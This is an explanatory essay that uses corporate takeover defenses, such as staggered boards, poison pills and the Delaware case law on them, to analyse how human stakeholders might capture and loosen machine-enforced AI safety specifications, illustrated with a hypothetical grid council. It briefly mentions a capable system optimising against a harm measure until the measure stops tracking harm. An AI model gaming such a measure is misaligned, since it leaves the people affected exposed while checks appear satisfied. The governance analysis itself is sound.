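# Corporate takeover defenses as models for protecting AI safety rules from capture

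## How agreed safety rules can be captured, and why companies are a guide

Corporate takeover defenses are rules and devices that make it harder for an outsider to gain control of a company against its board's wishes. American companies have been inventing them since the nineteenth century. *Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2023), a survey of the research, reports that more than 99% of mature firms and 92% of newly listed ones have at least one of six common defenses.

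Takeover defenses are relevant to AI safety because some researchers propose governing powerful AI systems by written rules that a machine enforces. People have to be able to change these rules, but a party that gains control of how they are changed can loosen or delete a rule without breaking it. Companies have long faced a similar problem, and economists have closely studied the drawbacks of their defenses as well as what they prevent.

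### Rules that a machine checks

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes the framework, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states precisely, in a form a machine can check, what the system may and may not do. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a proposed action or system satisfies the specification, or at least to put a firm bound on the probability that it doesn't, and blocks anything that fails this check.

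A proof is more appealing than ordinary testing because it covers every case the world model allows for, whereas testers can only report the failures they find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and users still got round its precautions within a day.

It covers nothing else, though, and the paper gives a simple formula for the gap. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system with a proof of safety over n steps will in reality stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. With a one in 10,000 chance of error per step, the guarantee for a day is about 97%. If the world drifts away from the model and the chance of error rises to one in 1,000, the guarantee falls to about 75%.

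That drift is one reason nobody can write a safety specification once and lock it permanently. Another is that designers rarely specify exactly what they intend, a gap that Dalrymple and colleagues stress. They warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the measure. The acceptable level of risk can also change, because under their definition it should ideally come out of collective deliberation, and people who deliberate can change their minds. They suggest, among other things, deploying a system only for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

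The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, built a £59 million programme around these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered £3.4 million for work on questions such as how stakeholders can deliberate about safety specifications and bargain where their goals conflict. It also proposed tools for developing specifications iteratively, with version control like that used for code. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it had since called off the selection for the programme's machine-learning strand and widened the rest into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. But the 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* still lists balancing an energy grid among the intended uses.

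An amendment channel is the procedure people use to change an agreed, machine-enforced rule. Capture means that one party has gained enough control over that channel to rewrite the rules for its own ends. Strict enforcement makes capture more dangerous. An engineer who receives a bad new instruction on paper can object, stall or read it narrowly, whereas a verifier applies the new limit from the next action onward. The better the verifier works, the more control over the system a party gains by capturing the amendment channel.

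### A hypothetical grid council

Electricity is a reasonable place to picture this. Dalrymple and colleagues name power grids among the critical infrastructure that their approach could secure. PSAL Oxford's project page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, describes research on AI agents that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. According to the page, system operators have not adopted one promising technique because it lacks safety guarantees. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), an independent review that published its report in September 2026, recommends, among other things, clear governance for increasing autonomy.

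The grid council is a hypothetical example. Twenty organisations run, supply or depend on a regional grid, and an AI system controls the flow of power through its lines. The organisations share 100 votes and elect a council of nine. Under the only rule in the safety specification, the verifier blocks any action of the AI controller unless it can prove that the predicted load on every line will stay under 90% of that line's rating (the highest load the line can safely carry). In the simplest version, without added protections, a majority of the votes cast decides each seat, all nine seats are up for election at once, and any five council members can change the rule.

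One member, a power producer, wants to raise the limit to 95% of a line's rating. On a line rated at 1,000 megawatts, that would allow 950 megawatts instead of 900, halving the safety margin, and the producer would sell much of the difference. Suppose the extra sales are worth $10 million a year to the producer, while the added risk of blackouts costs the region an expected $60 million a year, of which the producer bears 5%, or $3 million. The producer would gain $7 million a year, while the region as a whole would lose $50 million.

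A push for 95% isn't necessarily capture. Better sensors or weather forecasts might justify the higher limit, and then the council ought to be able to adopt it. The number in the specification would be the same either way, so the difference lies in whose goals the change serves and how its backers got their majority.

The average member holds five votes, so a producer of average size needs 46 more to reach the 51 that would let it fill all nine seats. If only 60 votes are cast, 31 in total are enough. It could get them by buying smaller members, paying others for their votes, or campaigning openly for a list of friendly candidates.

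A captor can also weaken the rule less noticeably by leaving the 90% limit alone and changing the predictions compared with it. If the world model underestimates every load by 5%, a predicted load of 90% is a real load of nearly 95% (90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 94.7). The amendment channel therefore has to cover the world model and the verifier's own code as well as the limit, or a captor will change whichever one the council left out.

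### The parts of a company

Shareholders own a company through shares, each of which normally carries one vote. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the managers and oversees them. Only the board and the shareholders together can change the charter, the company's founding document. The bylaws rank below the charter and cover matters such as how meetings work.

Someone who wants control of a company but cannot get its board's agreement can appeal directly to shareholders in two main ways. A tender offer is a public offer to buy their shares, typically above the market price. In a proxy contest, the challenger asks shareholders to let it vote their shares for its own board candidates. Acquiring control in either way against the board's wishes is a hostile takeover. Karpoff and Wittry trace such contests back to the 1860s. In 1929, John D. Rockefeller Jr. used a proxy contest to oust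 the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana.

Managers first defended their companies from capture by bending the companies' own rules. According to Karpoff and Wittry, nineteenth-century managers moved shareholder meetings, changed the bylaws without notice and issued new shares to friendly investors.

Lawyers who advise boards today describe the purpose of takeover defenses more gently. Perkins Coie's *Corporate Structural Defenses to Takeovers*, a chapter of the law firm's handbook, says that defenses give a board time and bargaining power to evaluate an offer, talk to shareholders and hold out for a better price. It also records institutional investors' complaint that defenses entrench existing management and deny shareholders valuable offers.

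Most of these parts have a counterpart in the grid council.

| Company | Grid council |
|---|---|
| Shareholder | Member organisation |
| Share with one vote | One of the 100 votes |
| Board of directors | The nine-seat council |
| Charter | Safety specification |
| Bylaws | The council's rules on meetings and elections |
| Bidder | Would-be captor, such as the producer that wants 95% |
| Tender offer | Buying votes, or the members that hold them |
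| Proxy contest | Campaigning for a rival list of candidates |

The comparison with companies is weakest in the fourth row. Amending a company's charter requires the approval of both the board and the shareholders, but in the plain version of the grid council, five council members can move the limit to 95% without the other organisations' approval. The most important text in the system is therefore easier to change than a charter, and much of what companies have to offer is ways to require approval from more than one body.

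### Capture, entrenchment and the case for leaving a threat in place

Rules that protect against capture by an outsider can also lead to entrenchment, in which office-holders use those rules to stay in place although those they serve would replace them. Suppose that hotter summers make the 90% limit unsafe and that members with 80 of the 100 votes want to lower it to 85%. Five council members with ties to the producers refuse, and election rules that the council once adopted to keep a captor out now keep those five in their seats. The grid is less safe even though no outsider has taken control.

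Economists have worried about entrenchment in companies largely because of an article that the legal scholar Henry Manne published in 1965. Until then, economists and lawyers saw mergers almost entirely as a threat to competition, as *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control* (McChesney, 1999) recounts. They also tended to regard small shareholders as helpless, because ownership was spread over thousands of people while managers held control and could serve themselves. Manne proposed in the article, *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (reprinted in part in Manne, 2009), that control of a company is a valuable asset in its own right and that buyers compete for it in a market.

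Manne assumes that a company's share price closely follows how well its managers run it. Suppose a company has 100 shares, which trade at $6 because its managers are poor but would be worth $10 under good ones. A bidder offers $8 a share and buys 51 shares for $408. The bidder then elects a new board and replaces the managers, which makes its shares worth $510, a gain of $102. The shareholders who sold made $2 a share, and those who did nothing saw their 49 shares rise from $294 to $490.

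The worse a company's management, the further its share price falls below what it could be under better managers, and the more attractive the company becomes as a takeover target. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to run the company well even before a bidder appears. In a passage that McChesney quotes, Manne argued that only takeovers provide "some assurance of competitive efficiency among corporate managers". He also thought that small shareholders benefit most from this and notice it least. On this view, a defense that makes takeovers impossible removes a protection from the shareholders in whose name the board adopts it.

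Karpoff and Wittry still treat the threat of takeover as a key disciplining force, though they find that decades of studies have not settled whether defenses help or hurt shareholders on average. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a law-review survey of the empirical work on mergers, goes further and concludes that the market for corporate control yields no meaningful benefits. If that is right, Manne's mechanism works in theory but is weak in practice, and insulating a board from takeover does less harm than his followers suppose.

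The general point of the argument carries over to the grid council, since a council that no coalition of members could ever unseat has little reason to listen to them. The mechanism mostly does not carry over. A bidder who buys 51% of a company also takes on 51% of any damage it goes on to do, while the power producer bears 5% of the cost of a blackout and can gain control without paying for the rest. A safety specification also has no share price that falls as the rule gets worse, so a limit that is too loose can look fine for years, until a line fails on a hot afternoon. Openness is probably the nearest substitute. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that one benefit of formal specifications is that outside observers and regulators can audit and discuss them. This would at least let members see a bad rule before it did harm.

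### Who decides, and what they decide

The largest mismatch is in what the devices protect. Karpoff and Wittry define a takeover defense, in the broad sense, as any action by a company that raises the cost or lowers the benefit to an outsider of gaining control of its board and top management. Such a defense protects the people who make the decisions. The members of the grid council instead want the load on the lines to stay under a safe limit, whoever sits on the council.

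Either can happen without the other. Defenses modeled on those of companies would make it slow and expensive for the producer to win five seats, but they would not stop it from persuading five sitting council members to vote for 95%, or from offering them good jobs afterwards. All nine seats could also change hands in a single election while the rule stayed at 90%. A company lawyer would call that a change of control, but the members might not mind at all.

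The emphasis on people makes sense for companies. Shareholders mostly want the company to do well, but they can't write down in advance which decisions will achieve that, so they pick directors and leave the decisions to them. A bad board can also be taken to court, whereas there is often nobody to appeal to when software applies a rule automatically. A safety specification is unusual because the members have managed to write down the decision itself. Protecting it requires limits on how the text can change. Company law has some of those too, chiefly clauses that require more than a simple majority of votes, usually for mergers and bylaw amendments.

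## Staggered boards: making a change of control slow

A staggered board works only through the timing of elections, so it is one of the easier takeover defenses to copy into a body that has no shares. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect all the directors every year. A company with a staggered board, also called a classified board, sorts its directors into classes, usually three, and elects one class a year, so each director serves for three years. Delaware has allowed staggered boards since 1899, and its law matters most here because more than half of American corporations are incorporated there, according to Andrews's law-review comment *Sugar & Cyanide*. Staggered boards spread in the 1950s, when, according to Karpoff and Wittry, managers wanted protection from proxy contests.

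### How many elections a buyer has to win

If a board's nine directors are divided into three classes of three, with one class elected each year, an outsider needs two annual elections to win a majority. The outsider can win at most three seats at the first meeting. The six remaining directors can still outvote the newcomers, choose the managers and refuse to sell the company. A year later, the outsider has to persuade the shareholders again to win three more seats, for a total of six.

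If a board has n seats in k equal classes, each election fills n/k of them. An outsider who needs m seats must win ⌈m × k / n⌉ elections, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Five seats on the nine-seat board take ⌈5 × 3 / 9⌉ = ⌈1.67⌉ = 2 elections. Seven seats, which an outsider would need if important decisions required seven votes, take ⌈2.33⌉ = 3. The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that the outsider wins every available seat in each election.

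An outsider has to win two elections, which takes a little over a year if they arrive just before an annual meeting and almost two years if they arrive just after one. During that time, a bidder has to keep its financing in place while the economy and the share price change. Meanwhile, the sitting directors can publish better results, look for a friendlier buyer or argue for a higher price.

A staggered board doesn't by itself prevent anyone from buying shares. A bidder could acquire 51% and outvote everyone else at two successive meetings. In practice a poison pill blocks that route by diluting any holder who passes a set stake without the board's consent. Only the board can withdraw the pill, so a bidder has to win control of the board before it can buy the company, and staggering slows that down.

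### Closing the shortcuts

A staggered board delays a buyer only if there is no quicker way to replace the directors. There are three obvious ones.

An outsider could try to abolish the classes, which Delaware lets a company create in its charter or its bylaws. Shareholders can often change bylaws by themselves, so if the classes are in the bylaws, a bidder with majority support could repeal them and then elect a whole new board. If the classes are in the charter, any change also needs the approval of the board, which is unlikely to give it during a takeover fight.

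Shareholders might also dismiss directors before their terms end. Companies with staggered boards usually allow this only "for cause", meaning serious misconduct or something close to it, and disagreeing with shareholders about a bid doesn't count. The last way around a staggered board is to add seats. If shareholders can enlarge a nine-seat board to 19 and fill the new seats themselves, an outsider can quickly win a majority without removing anybody. Companies prevent this by giving the board alone the power to set its size and fill new seats.

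Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, call a staggered board "effective" when a bidder needs two annual meetings to gain majority control. They propose that courts stop managers from blocking a bid after the managers lose one election fought over it.

### Air Products and Airgas

The best-documented test of a staggered board began in October 2009. Air Products, a large producer of industrial gases, privately offered to buy Airgas, which sold gas in cylinders, for $60 a share in Air Products stock. Airgas had nine directors in three classes and a poison pill that would take effect at a stake of 15%. Its board unanimously rejected the offer. In February 2010 Air Products publicly launched a tender offer of $60 in cash for every share and announced that it would run three candidates for Airgas's board.

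The dispute came before William Chandler, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes. *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* (Chandler, 2011) describes how Airgas's board first delayed the 2010 annual meeting. The bylaws required the meeting to be held no later than August, but in April the board changed them so that it could choose the date, and then chose September 15. One director testified that the board wanted more time to inform shareholders and show them good results.

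Air Products raised its bid to $63.50 in July and $65.50 in September, and threatened to withdraw unless shareholders backed its three board candidates. Shareholders elected all three, and Peter McCausland, Airgas's founder and chief executive, lost his seat. Eight days later the board added a tenth seat and gave it to McCausland.

Air Products had also asked shareholders to approve a bylaw that moved the next annual meeting to January 2011, four months away, and kept all later meetings in January. Winning three more seats at that meeting would have given it six out of ten, according to CHEManager (2010), a trade publication. The bylaw kept the staggered classes but shortened the time between elections, which helps a bidder nearly as much as abolishing the classes would. It passed with 51.8% of the votes cast, but only 45.8% of the shares entitled to vote. Airgas's charter required 67% of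 all voting power to remove a director without cause or to adopt any bylaw inconsistent with the staggered terms.

Airgas challenged the bylaw in court, and the case depended on the charter's wording. Each director's term ran until the annual meeting held "in the third year following the year of their election". A January 2011 meeting fit those words for a director elected in 2008. Chandler found the wording ambiguous, resolved the doubt in favour of the shareholders' right to vote, and upheld the bylaw on October 8.

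The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him on November 23. Writing for the court in *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc*, Ridgely (2010) agreed that the words were ambiguous, but looked at how companies had used them. Of 89 large Delaware companies with staggered boards, 58 had similar wording, and 46 of those told their shareholders that directors served three years. Air Products also used the wording and described it that way. The court held that 28 months was not approximately three years, so the bylaw amounted to a "de facto removal" of directors without the necessary 67% vote. It declined to say exactly how far a company could move its meeting.

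In December Air Products made what it called its best and final offer, $70 a share. The Airgas board refused, valuing the company at $78 or more a share in a sale. By then the board included three directors nominated by Air Products, which had promised shareholders that they would be independent. All three voted with the rest of the board, and one told his colleagues, "We have to protect the pill."

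Chandler had to decide whether the board could keep the pill in place after losing an election and after a year of public argument. Delaware courts strike down a defense if it makes winning control realistically unattainable, and Air Products argued that a pill and a staggered board together had that effect. Chandler noted that, as far as he knew, no bidder had ever won two successive contests against a staggered board in order to remove a pill, and Airgas's own expert agreed. But months earlier the Delaware Supreme Court had ruled that the combination delays a determined bidder without preventing control. Although Chandler wrote that he personally believed the pill had already served its legitimate purpose, he was bound by that ruling and decided for Airgas on February 15, 2011.

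One more route remained in theory, because Airgas, unlike most companies with staggered boards, allowed its shareholders to dismiss the entire board without cause between annual meetings if 67% of all shares were in favour. By its lawyers' count, only six of the 85 Delaware companies in the Fortune 500 with staggered boards gave shareholders this right. Because of it, Airgas lacked an effective staggered board as Bebchuk and colleagues define the term.

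The vote was harder to win than it looked, however. Airgas's officers and directors owned 11% of the shares, and holders of another 12% had not voted even in the hard-fought contest in September. Air Products owned 2% and needed another 65%, which meant winning more than 85% of the 75% realistically available. An expert witness for Air Products said he could recall no contested election with such a margin in 46 years. Airgas's expert thought it easily achievable but had no example either, and Chandler found neither expert convincing.

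Air Products let its offer expire on the day of the ruling, as Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Poison Pill in Takeover Battle for Airgas* (2011) records. Arnold & Porter's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Airgas Pill* (2011) advises that investors who had wanted to sell should make sure a company has no staggered board long before anyone bids for it.

Whether the delay was good for shareholders depends on the period measured. It helped to raise the bid from $60 to $70 a share, or about $840 million in total on roughly 84 million shares. Shareholders never got the chance to take that money, but in 2016 the French company Air Liquide bought Airgas for roughly twice Air Products' last price. The board's defenders often cite this sale, and it's a fair point about Airgas. But share prices in general had risen a good deal in the five years before the sale, and one company isn't enough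 evidence of what boards usually do with the time they gain.

### Whether staggering helps shareholders

Bebchuk and colleagues studied hostile bids in the late 1990s and found that targets with effective staggered boards were considerably more likely to stay independent. They also found that shareholders in the targets that stayed independent were worse off on average than if the company had been sold. Few people dispute the finding about independence, but they disagree about how staggered boards affect value, including at the great majority of companies that never receive a hostile bid.

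Comparing the market values of companies with and without staggered boards can't show whether the boards lower value, because weak companies may be the ones most anxious to keep their defenses. Cohen and Wang (2013) avoided this problem in *How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* by studying the Airgas bylaw case. The October ruling suddenly weakened staggered boards at many Delaware companies, and its reversal less than seven weeks later restored them. The companies had chosen neither change. If investors think staggered boards lower value, shares of the affected companies should have risen relative to others after the ruling and fallen after the reversal, which is what Cohen and Wang reported.

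Amihud and Stoyanov (2017), in *Do Staggered Boards Harm Shareholders?*, reported that the result lost statistical significance under other choices of sample and method. Cohen and Wang replied with further tests in which it held up. Even if Cohen and Wang are right, price movements over a few days reflect what investors expected, and investors can be wrong about a defense whose benefits take years to appear.

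Studies over longer periods are more favourable to staggered boards. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, followed companies as they adopted or dropped staggered boards. They found no sign that adoption lowered value, and a positive relation between adoption and value at companies that depend on innovation or on close ties with employees, suppliers and customers. They explain this as an effect of commitment, since a supplier will invest more in a relationship that a future bidder can't easily end. Other changes at a company may still have influenced both its choice of board and its value, so the study doesn't entirely settle cause and effect.

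Daines, Li and Wang (2021), in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, studied a cleaner setting, a 1990 Massachusetts law that imposed staggered boards on companies incorporated in the state. After the law passed, Tobin's q (market value divided by the replacement cost of assets) rose at these companies, along with investment and patenting. The gains were concentrated in innovative firms. Massachusetts had many young technology companies, so we can probably infer little from this result about an old manufacturer with steady profits and few new ideas.

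The studies disagree partly because they measure different things in different companies. A target with a generous offer suffers a definite loss when its board can refuse for two years, whereas a young firm halfway through a research project may gain from directors who needn't worry about being voted out next spring. This fits Karpoff and Wittry's conclusion that the costs and benefits of defenses vary between firms and over the life of a single firm. The trends they report fit it too, since large firms have moved away from staggered boards since 2000 while small firms have adopted more of them. The standard database covers mainly large firms and misses the second trend.

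A company that outgrows its staggered board may struggle to remove it, because the directors can veto a change to the charter and keep the board staggered after shareholders have turned against it. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Pill*, Kahan and Rock are fairly relaxed about takeover defenses in general. They think that more independent boards and pay tied to the share price made the pill acceptable to shareholders. But they also warn that the combination of pills and staggered boards could become "stale and entrenched".

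### Staggering the grid council

The grid council's nine seats divide into three classes of three. Under staggered elections, the producer that wants the 95% limit could no longer fill all nine seats in one vote. It would win three, then have to win again a year later to reach the five it needs.

How much this hurts the producer depends on how it gets its votes. If it campaigns for friendly candidates or pays other members for their support, it has to do so twice, and the second time the other members know what it is after. A producer that has bought several smaller members outright already controls their votes at every election, so the second contest takes little extra effort.

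The producer can also wait out the delay at fairly low cost. The higher limit is worth $7 million a year to it, or $70 million over ten years, and a one-year delay reduces that to $63 million. A corporate bidder has to keep billions of dollars in financing available while it waits, but the producer only has to keep running its power stations.

If two sitting council members who aren't up for election already agree with the producer, it needs only three more, and it can gain them in a single election. If five sitting members agree, it needs no election, so staggering does nothing against a producer that bribes sitting members or threatens to end their supply contracts. Staggering may even make this slightly worse, since a member with a three-year term stays useful for longer to whoever controls them.

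The newly elected directors at Airgas resisted Air Products, the company that had nominated them, but council members could not be counted on to do the same. Directors of a Delaware company owe legal duties to all its shareholders, and Air Products had chosen experienced outsiders with no stake in the outcome. The producer could nominate its own employees to the council. Only a rule requiring council members to act for the whole region, with someone able to enforce it, would provide comparable assurance of their independence.

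Staggered terms also need protection from bylaw changes. If a simple majority of member votes can change the council's bylaws, the producer could bring the next election forward to the following week, and sitting council members could postpone it. It is safer to fix the election dates, term lengths and number of seats in a text that neither the council nor a majority of members can change alone. If the number of seats isn't fixed, a producer with three seats could gain a majority by enlarging the council and filling the new seats.

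Staggering also slows the repair of a bad rule. Suppose the producer does win, the members then see what 95% means in practice, and they defeat the producer at every later election. With annual elections, the two systems compare as follows.

| Election | All nine seats at once | Three seats a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producer wins all nine; limit rises to 95% | Producer wins three; limit stays at 90% |
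| 2 | Members win all nine back; limit returns to 90% | Producer wins three more and has six; limit rises to 95% |
| 3 | Limit stays at 90% | The only seats up are the three the producer never held; limit stays at 95% |
| 4 | Limit stays at 90% | Members win back three and have six; limit returns to 90% |

The bad limit lasts one year without staggering and two years with it. At a net loss to the region of $50 million a year, staggering raises the total loss from $50 million to $100 million. The producer needs longer to gain control when terms are staggered, but removing it afterward also takes longer.

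Honest mistakes and changed conditions raise a milder version of the problem. After hotter summers, five council members refuse to lower the limit to 85%, and the other four need one more seat to outvote them. If all nine seats were up for election at once, voters could settle the matter at the next vote. On a staggered council, the three seats up that year might all belong to members who already support the change, and the region would spend another summer at 90%.

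The case for staggering the council therefore rests on the year between the first election and the second, when the members can see three newcomers who want a looser limit and have time to organise. On the figures above, if the producer would otherwise be certain to win, staggering is worthwhile only if the warning gives the members a better than even chance of stopping it at the second election. Twenty organisations that follow the council's business closely might well manage that. If most of them don't vote, like the holders of 40 votes when only 60 are cast, their chances are much worse.

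## Poison pills and the courts that police them

A poison pill keeps a bidder from buying the company while a staggered board makes it wait. The pill, formally a stockholder rights plan, lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level. The bidder then owns a much smaller part of the company than it paid for. Anderson (2026), in *The Evolution of the Poison Pill*, rates it as probably the most effective defense managers have.

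### How a flip-in pill works

A board can adopt a pill in one meeting, without a shareholder vote. It issues one right for each existing share, and the rights do nothing until somebody crosses the trigger, now usually a stake of 10% to 15%. Ten days later the rights "flip in", and each one lets its holder pay a fixed exercise price for new shares worth twice as much. The rights of whoever crossed the trigger become void.

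Suppose a company has 100 shares at $10 each and a buyer has acquired 20 of them. If the exercise price is $10, each of the other 80 rights lets its holder buy two new shares for a total of $10. If holders exercise all 80 rights, the company issues 160 shares and collects $800.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 100 | 260 |
| Value of the company | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| Value of one share | $10 | $6.92 |
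| Buyer's votes | 20% | 7.7% |
| Value of the buyer's 20 shares | $200 | $138 |

The buyer has lost about $62, which the other shareholders have gained. Each of them started with a $10 share, paid another $10, and now has three shares worth $20.77 in total.

Real pills usually dilute more, because boards typically set the exercise price at three to five times the share price. At an exercise price of $40, each right in the example would buy eight shares. The buyer's share of the votes would fall to 2.7%, and its stake would be worth about $114. A higher exercise price would push its votes towards zero, but the buyer could never lose more than half its money, since the new shares cost $5 each and the share price can't fall below that.

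At a high exercise price such as $40, the other shareholders would have to pay $3,200 in total to buy shares in a company worth $1,000. Modern pills therefore let the board exchange each right for one free share. In the example, that would create 80 new shares and leave the buyer with 11.1% of the votes and a stake worth $111. If the buyer kept buying shares, the board could adopt another pill and dilute the buyer's stake again.

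Before anyone crosses the trigger, the board can also redeem the rights, which means cancelling them for a token sum, if it wants to accept an offer. The board loses this power once a buyer crosses the trigger, sometimes after a short delay, because the buyer could otherwise win control of the board and cancel its own dilution.

A sensible bidder therefore stops below the trigger and tries to persuade the board or replace it through a proxy contest. Buyers almost never test a pill by crossing the trigger. The software company Versata did so at a smaller rival, Selectica, whose board then diluted Versata's stake. Selectica had trouble determining who was entitled to the new shares, and boards now commonly put the shares into a trust while they work that out.

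### Shadow pills

Since a board can adopt a pill overnight, every company without one has what lawyers call a shadow pill. Many boards keep a finished draft "on the shelf". The number of companies with a pill in force is therefore a poor measure of how many have its protection.

The number of active poison pills at American public companies fell from 946 at the end of 2009 to 55 at the end of 2019, according to figures in *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation* (McCormick, 2021), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling. Proxy advisers, who tell big investors how to vote, disapprove of pills, so boards have a reason not to keep one in place when nobody is bidding. Boards also lose little by dropping a pill, because they can adopt another in a day or two.

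How easily a bidder can replace the directors who control the pill matters more than whether the company already has one. A company with no pill and an effective staggered board is harder to take over than one that has a pill but elects its whole board every year.

### What the studies of pills found

Most of the early research consists of event studies, which compare a company's share price just after an announcement with the price investors would otherwise have expected. Anderson lists several from the 1980s that found that share prices fell when companies adopted pills, especially if the companies were already the subject of takeover rumours. But a 1995 study by Comment and Schwert found that pills raised the price bidders paid to shareholders and did not systematically prevent takeovers. The legal scholar John Coates reviewed this literature in 2000 and called it weak and inconsistent.

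A board can adopt a poison pill at any time, an option known as the shadow pill, so announcing one gives it no new power. Investors react instead to what the announcement suggests. It may mean that a bid is on the way, which is good news, or that the directors intend to fight a bid, which usually isn't.

Companies with poison pills tend to have lower values, but this does not show that pills lower value. Emiliano Catan's *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills* (2019) looked at pills that boards adopted on a "clear day", with no bidder in sight, and found that the fall in value came before the pill. If so, an unused pill does little harm or good, as one would expect if every company has a "shadow pill" anyway, meaning that its board can adopt a pill when a bidder appears.

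When share prices crashed in March 2020 during the pandemic, about 50 companies responded by adopting pills by the end of May, most of them for one year. Gordon's *The Rejected Threat of Corporate Vote Suppression* discusses a study of these "crisis pills" by Eldar and Wittry. At companies hit hard by the crash where an investor had recently built up a meaningful stake, shares rose 12.7% on the day of adoption and 24% over a ten-day window. Companies without such an investor saw no gain. Eldar and Wittry infer that a pill can help managers concentrate during an emergency.

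Gordon doubts this. The sample of companies is small, and investors may have taken the pill as a sign that someone was about to make a well-priced offer, with the board now able to run an auction. That explanation fits the results at least as well, since the gains appeared only where someone was already buying. The feared wave of takeover bids did not come.

Adopting a pill may also hurt a director's career. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry, in *The Consequences to Directors of Deploying Poison Pills*, found that after adopting pills, directors received fewer votes and lost their seats more often, including at other companies. This gives directors some reason to hesitate, but less if they are about to lose their jobs to a bidder anyway.

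### How Delaware judges test a pill

Judges normally leave business decisions to the board. They look harder at takeover defenses because directors who block a bid may be protecting their own positions rather than shareholders. Their test comes from *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, a 1985 ruling of the Delaware Supreme Court. The directors must show that they had reasonable grounds to believe the company was threatened, and that their response was reasonable in relation to the threat. A response fails if it makes a change of control practically impossible or forces shareholders into a particular choice. Otherwise it must fall within a range of reasonable measures.

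The threat in *Unocal* was a two-tier offer. Suppose a company's 100 shares trade at $10. A bidder offers $12 each for 51 of them, and says it will later pay $7 each for the other 49. If everyone sells, the bidder takes 51% of each person's shares at $12 and the rest at $7, an average of $9.55. Shareholders as a group would do better to refuse. But each has a reason to sell, because anyone who refuses while the others sell gets only $7, and a shareholder loses nothing by offering to sell if the bid fails.

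Later in 1985 the same court approved a pill for the first time, in *Moran v. Household International*. That early version had only a "flip-over", which let shareholders buy the bidder's shares at a discount if the bidder later merged with the company. A patient buyer could avoid it by taking control without merging. Anderson compared the texts of 3,500 pills and found that several law firms took about a decade to add the parts that make pills so strong today. He argues that the court's approval was the decisive step, which in effect let private lawyers write takeover law for their clients.

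The judges in *Moran* approved the pill partly because a bidder could still get around it by winning a proxy contest and having the new directors redeem the rights. Kahan and Rock, in *Anti-Activist Poison Pills*, consider this route critical to the pill's legitimacy. Delaware judges protected it in 1998 by striking down pills that barred newly elected directors from redeeming the rights, either permanently or for a period after their election.

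Judges have been much more lenient about what counts as a threat. In 1989 the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that a low price alone is a threat, because shareholders might sell by mistake. Courts usually believe a board that calls a price too low, which is why Airgas could keep its pill for more than a year against an all-cash offer.

The same argument fails when shareholders are voting instead of selling. Directors may not justify a takeover defense by claiming that shareholders would otherwise elect the wrong people. Kahan and Rock explain that if shareholders can't be trusted to choose directors, the present directors have no legitimacy either, because the same shareholders elected them.

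### A culture and a pandemic as threats

The case of craigslist, a classified advertising website, tested whether a company's character could justify a pill. Craig Newmark, its founder, and James Buckmaster, its chief executive, ran it largely as a community service and charged for very few listings. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and launched a competing site in 2007, as its contract allowed (Chandler, 2010, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*). Newmark held 42.6% and Buckmaster 29%. They asked eBay to sell its shares, and when it refused, they took three measures on New Year's Day 2008.

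One was a pill that any of the three owners would trigger by buying another 0.01% of the shares. An outsider would trigger it by going above 15%, so eBay couldn't easily sell its stake to a single buyer. Newmark and Buckmaster also offered owners one new share for every five they held if they gave craigslist first refusal on a sale. The two men accepted their own offer and eBay declined, which cut eBay's holding to 24.9%. Finally, they staggered the elections for the three board seats. Under craigslist's voting rules, eBay could elect one director when all three seats were open together, but it couldn't win a seat that came up alone.

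Chandler cancelled the pill and the share offer. Newmark and Buckmaster argued that they were protecting craigslist's culture from eBay, but Chandler found that they hadn't proved the company had the distinctive culture they claimed, according to a lawyer's summary, *Delaware Chancery Rescinds Poison Pill at Craigslist* (2010). Voss (2010), in *The eBay Decision*, calls this the first Delaware ruling on whether defending a company's culture can justify a pill when that defense is "divorced from any effort to promote shareholder value". Morris James' *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark, C.A. 3705-CC (September 9, 2010)* (2010) concludes that owners who want to run a company as a hobby shouldn't take investors' money.

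The staggered board survived, although it was the measure that deprived eBay of its director. Chandler reviewed it under the ordinary lenient standard because, Morris James explains, the majority already controlled who sat on the board. A minority owner could reasonably feel that Chandler had scrutinized the wrong measure most closely.

The Williams Companies, which handles about 30% of America's natural gas, adopted the most aggressive pill of the pandemic. Its share price fell about 55% between January and March 19, 2020. One director, a retired takeover lawyer who called pills "the nuclear weapon of corporate governance", proposed a pill with a 5% trigger. The directors settled on it at a 75-minute meeting before they had seen a draft, and formally approved it the next day in 40 minutes. Most later admitted they hadn't read its key terms before the lawsuit began.

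Williams aimed its pill at activists, investors who buy a small stake and press for changes in how managers run a company. Nobody was trying to buy Williams. The trigger level matters little to a bidder, who profits from owning the whole company. Air Products, for example, owned less than 2% of Airgas when it bid. An activist profits only on the shares it already has, so a low trigger can make a campaign not worth its cost.

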